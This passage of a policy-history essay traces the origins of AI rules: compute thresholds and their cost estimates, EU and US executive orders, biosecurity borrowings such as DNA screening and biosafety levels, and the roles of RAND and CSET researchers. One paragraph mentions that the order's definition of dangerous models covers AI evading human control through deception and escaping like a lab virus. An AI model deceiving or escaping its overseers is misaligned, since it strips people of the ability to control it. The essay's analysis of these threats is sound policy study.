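SB 1047 had added a second test, that the computing power used in training must cost more than $100 million. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, calculated what 10^26 operations would cost in 2024:

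- an H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, or 8 × 10^14 at 40% efficiency;
- that is 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the training run takes about 34.7 million chip-hours;
- at $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $69 million;
- allowing half as much again for failures brings the total to about $104 million.

The two tests therefore covered nearly the same models at first. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have excluded more and more models above 10^26.

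The origin of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is harder to trace. ABC News describes the EU as following in Biden's footsteps, and negotiators agreed on the AI Act about six weeks after he signed the order. They used the same unit, but they chose a number ten times lower and counted more activities towards it, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Microsoft had also recommended a compute threshold to them in October 2023. The shared unit suggests that the European and American rules are related, but it doesn't show that one came directly from the other.

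*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 covered existing models such as GPT-4, whereas no known model had passed 10^26 at the time of writing. Clark estimated that reaching the EU threshold would cost only about $10 million and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

The US government has since moved away from a public numerical threshold. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a June 2026 order under which agencies identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests, with the National Security Agency making the final decision. Officials still single out the most powerful models but have changed how they measure them, as earlier officials did for computers when they dropped MTOPS.

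### What came from biosecurity

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent the release or misuse of dangerous organisms. People in that field also use "dual-use" for research that could help either to cure a disease or to spread one. The executive order could have taken the term from export control or from biosecurity, so finding it in a safety paper as well doesn't show that the order drew on the paper. Stanford researchers introduced "foundation model" in 2021, so that part of "dual-use foundation model" is better evidence of a debt to AI research than "dual-use" is.

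The list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is just as old, and security agencies were using it long before anyone worried that a chatbot might help make such weapons. The order's definition of a dangerous model adds two other threats, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. Such deception has no obvious precedent in arms control or biosecurity, so it is the part of the definition that points most clearly to AI safety research. The idea of an AI escaping is less distinctive, since the memo's author explained it by comparing it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

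People who borrow an idea sometimes acknowledge the source. Laboratories follow four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described its AI Safety Levels as loosely modelled on them, though it based the precautions on an AI model's abilities instead of an organism's danger. SB 53 requires large developers to explain their capability thresholds but doesn't mention biosafety, so readers can't trace this part of its background from the law's text alone.

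The order's section on DNA borrows more directly from biosecurity policy. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. The government first issued guidance on this in 2010, and the order told officials to build on existing guidance. Alstott had recommended compulsory screening six weeks before the order, but both he and the drafters could have taken the idea from biosecurity policy. Both also put DNA screening and AI training in the same plan. This is only mild evidence of a link, since many people in 2023 worried that AI would make biological attacks easier.

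In a request for comments, the White House also asked whether "inspiration" could come from risk management in other sectors. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, replied that July. An older practice could therefore have reached the drafters through a safety researcher's reply.

### Inventing, adapting and carrying

Researchers can contribute to a law in three ways that the phrase "came from AI safety research" runs together:

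- **Inventing** an idea means producing something that no older field had.
- **Adapting** an idea means changing an older one to fit a new problem.
- **Carrying** an idea means bringing it to lawmakers without changing it much.

Inventing, adapting and passing on an idea each require different evidence. To show that researchers invented an idea, someone has to search older fields, such as export control and biosecurity, and find nothing similar. If researchers adapted the idea, their change should reappear in the law. If they passed it on unchanged, there may be no trace of their role in the text, so the evidence has to come from meetings, emails and drafts.

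The compute threshold is best described as an adaptation of export controls. Its supporters kept the numerical limit and the reporting duty, replaced computing speed with the total operations that AI developers already counted, and applied the result to domestic companies. RAND probably brought the idea to the White House, given Matheny's early testimony and RAND's admission that it made recommendations for the executive order.

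How much RAND carried is easier to judge by checking Senator Ted Cruz's claim, in his letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order covers many of the same subjects but imposes much weaker duties:

| Alstott's recommendation | The order |
|---|---|
| Developers must keep powerful models secure | Developers must report how they protect them |
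| Independent assessors review models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of safety tests |
| DNA makers must screen any fragment above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Officials encourage screening and make it a condition of research funding |

If the drafters started from RAND's proposals, they adapted them heavily.

The same people worked in several of these fields, which is the hardest complication in tracing the research. Before joining RAND, Alstott managed intelligence research on AI and biosecurity, then worked on technology policy at the White House. Matheny, CSET's founder, worked in the White House while officials were preparing the chip controls. When Matheny told Congress in 2023 that companies should report their training runs, he could have been speaking as a safety researcher, a former security official or both.

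The fields also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner, and gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, according to Cruz's letter. It also funded biosecurity research. Shared funding makes it more likely that people in these fields knew one another's ideas, but it doesn't show that the funder supplied any of those ideas.

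Matheny and Alstott drew on several sources at once, and their careers spanned both export control and safety research, so the compute threshold can't be attributed to just one of those fields. Matheny may have been the first to propose a legal rule based on a model's total training operations instead of a machine's speed. He did so in April 2023, but the unsigned memo may be just as old, and an earlier draft of either document could name someone else.
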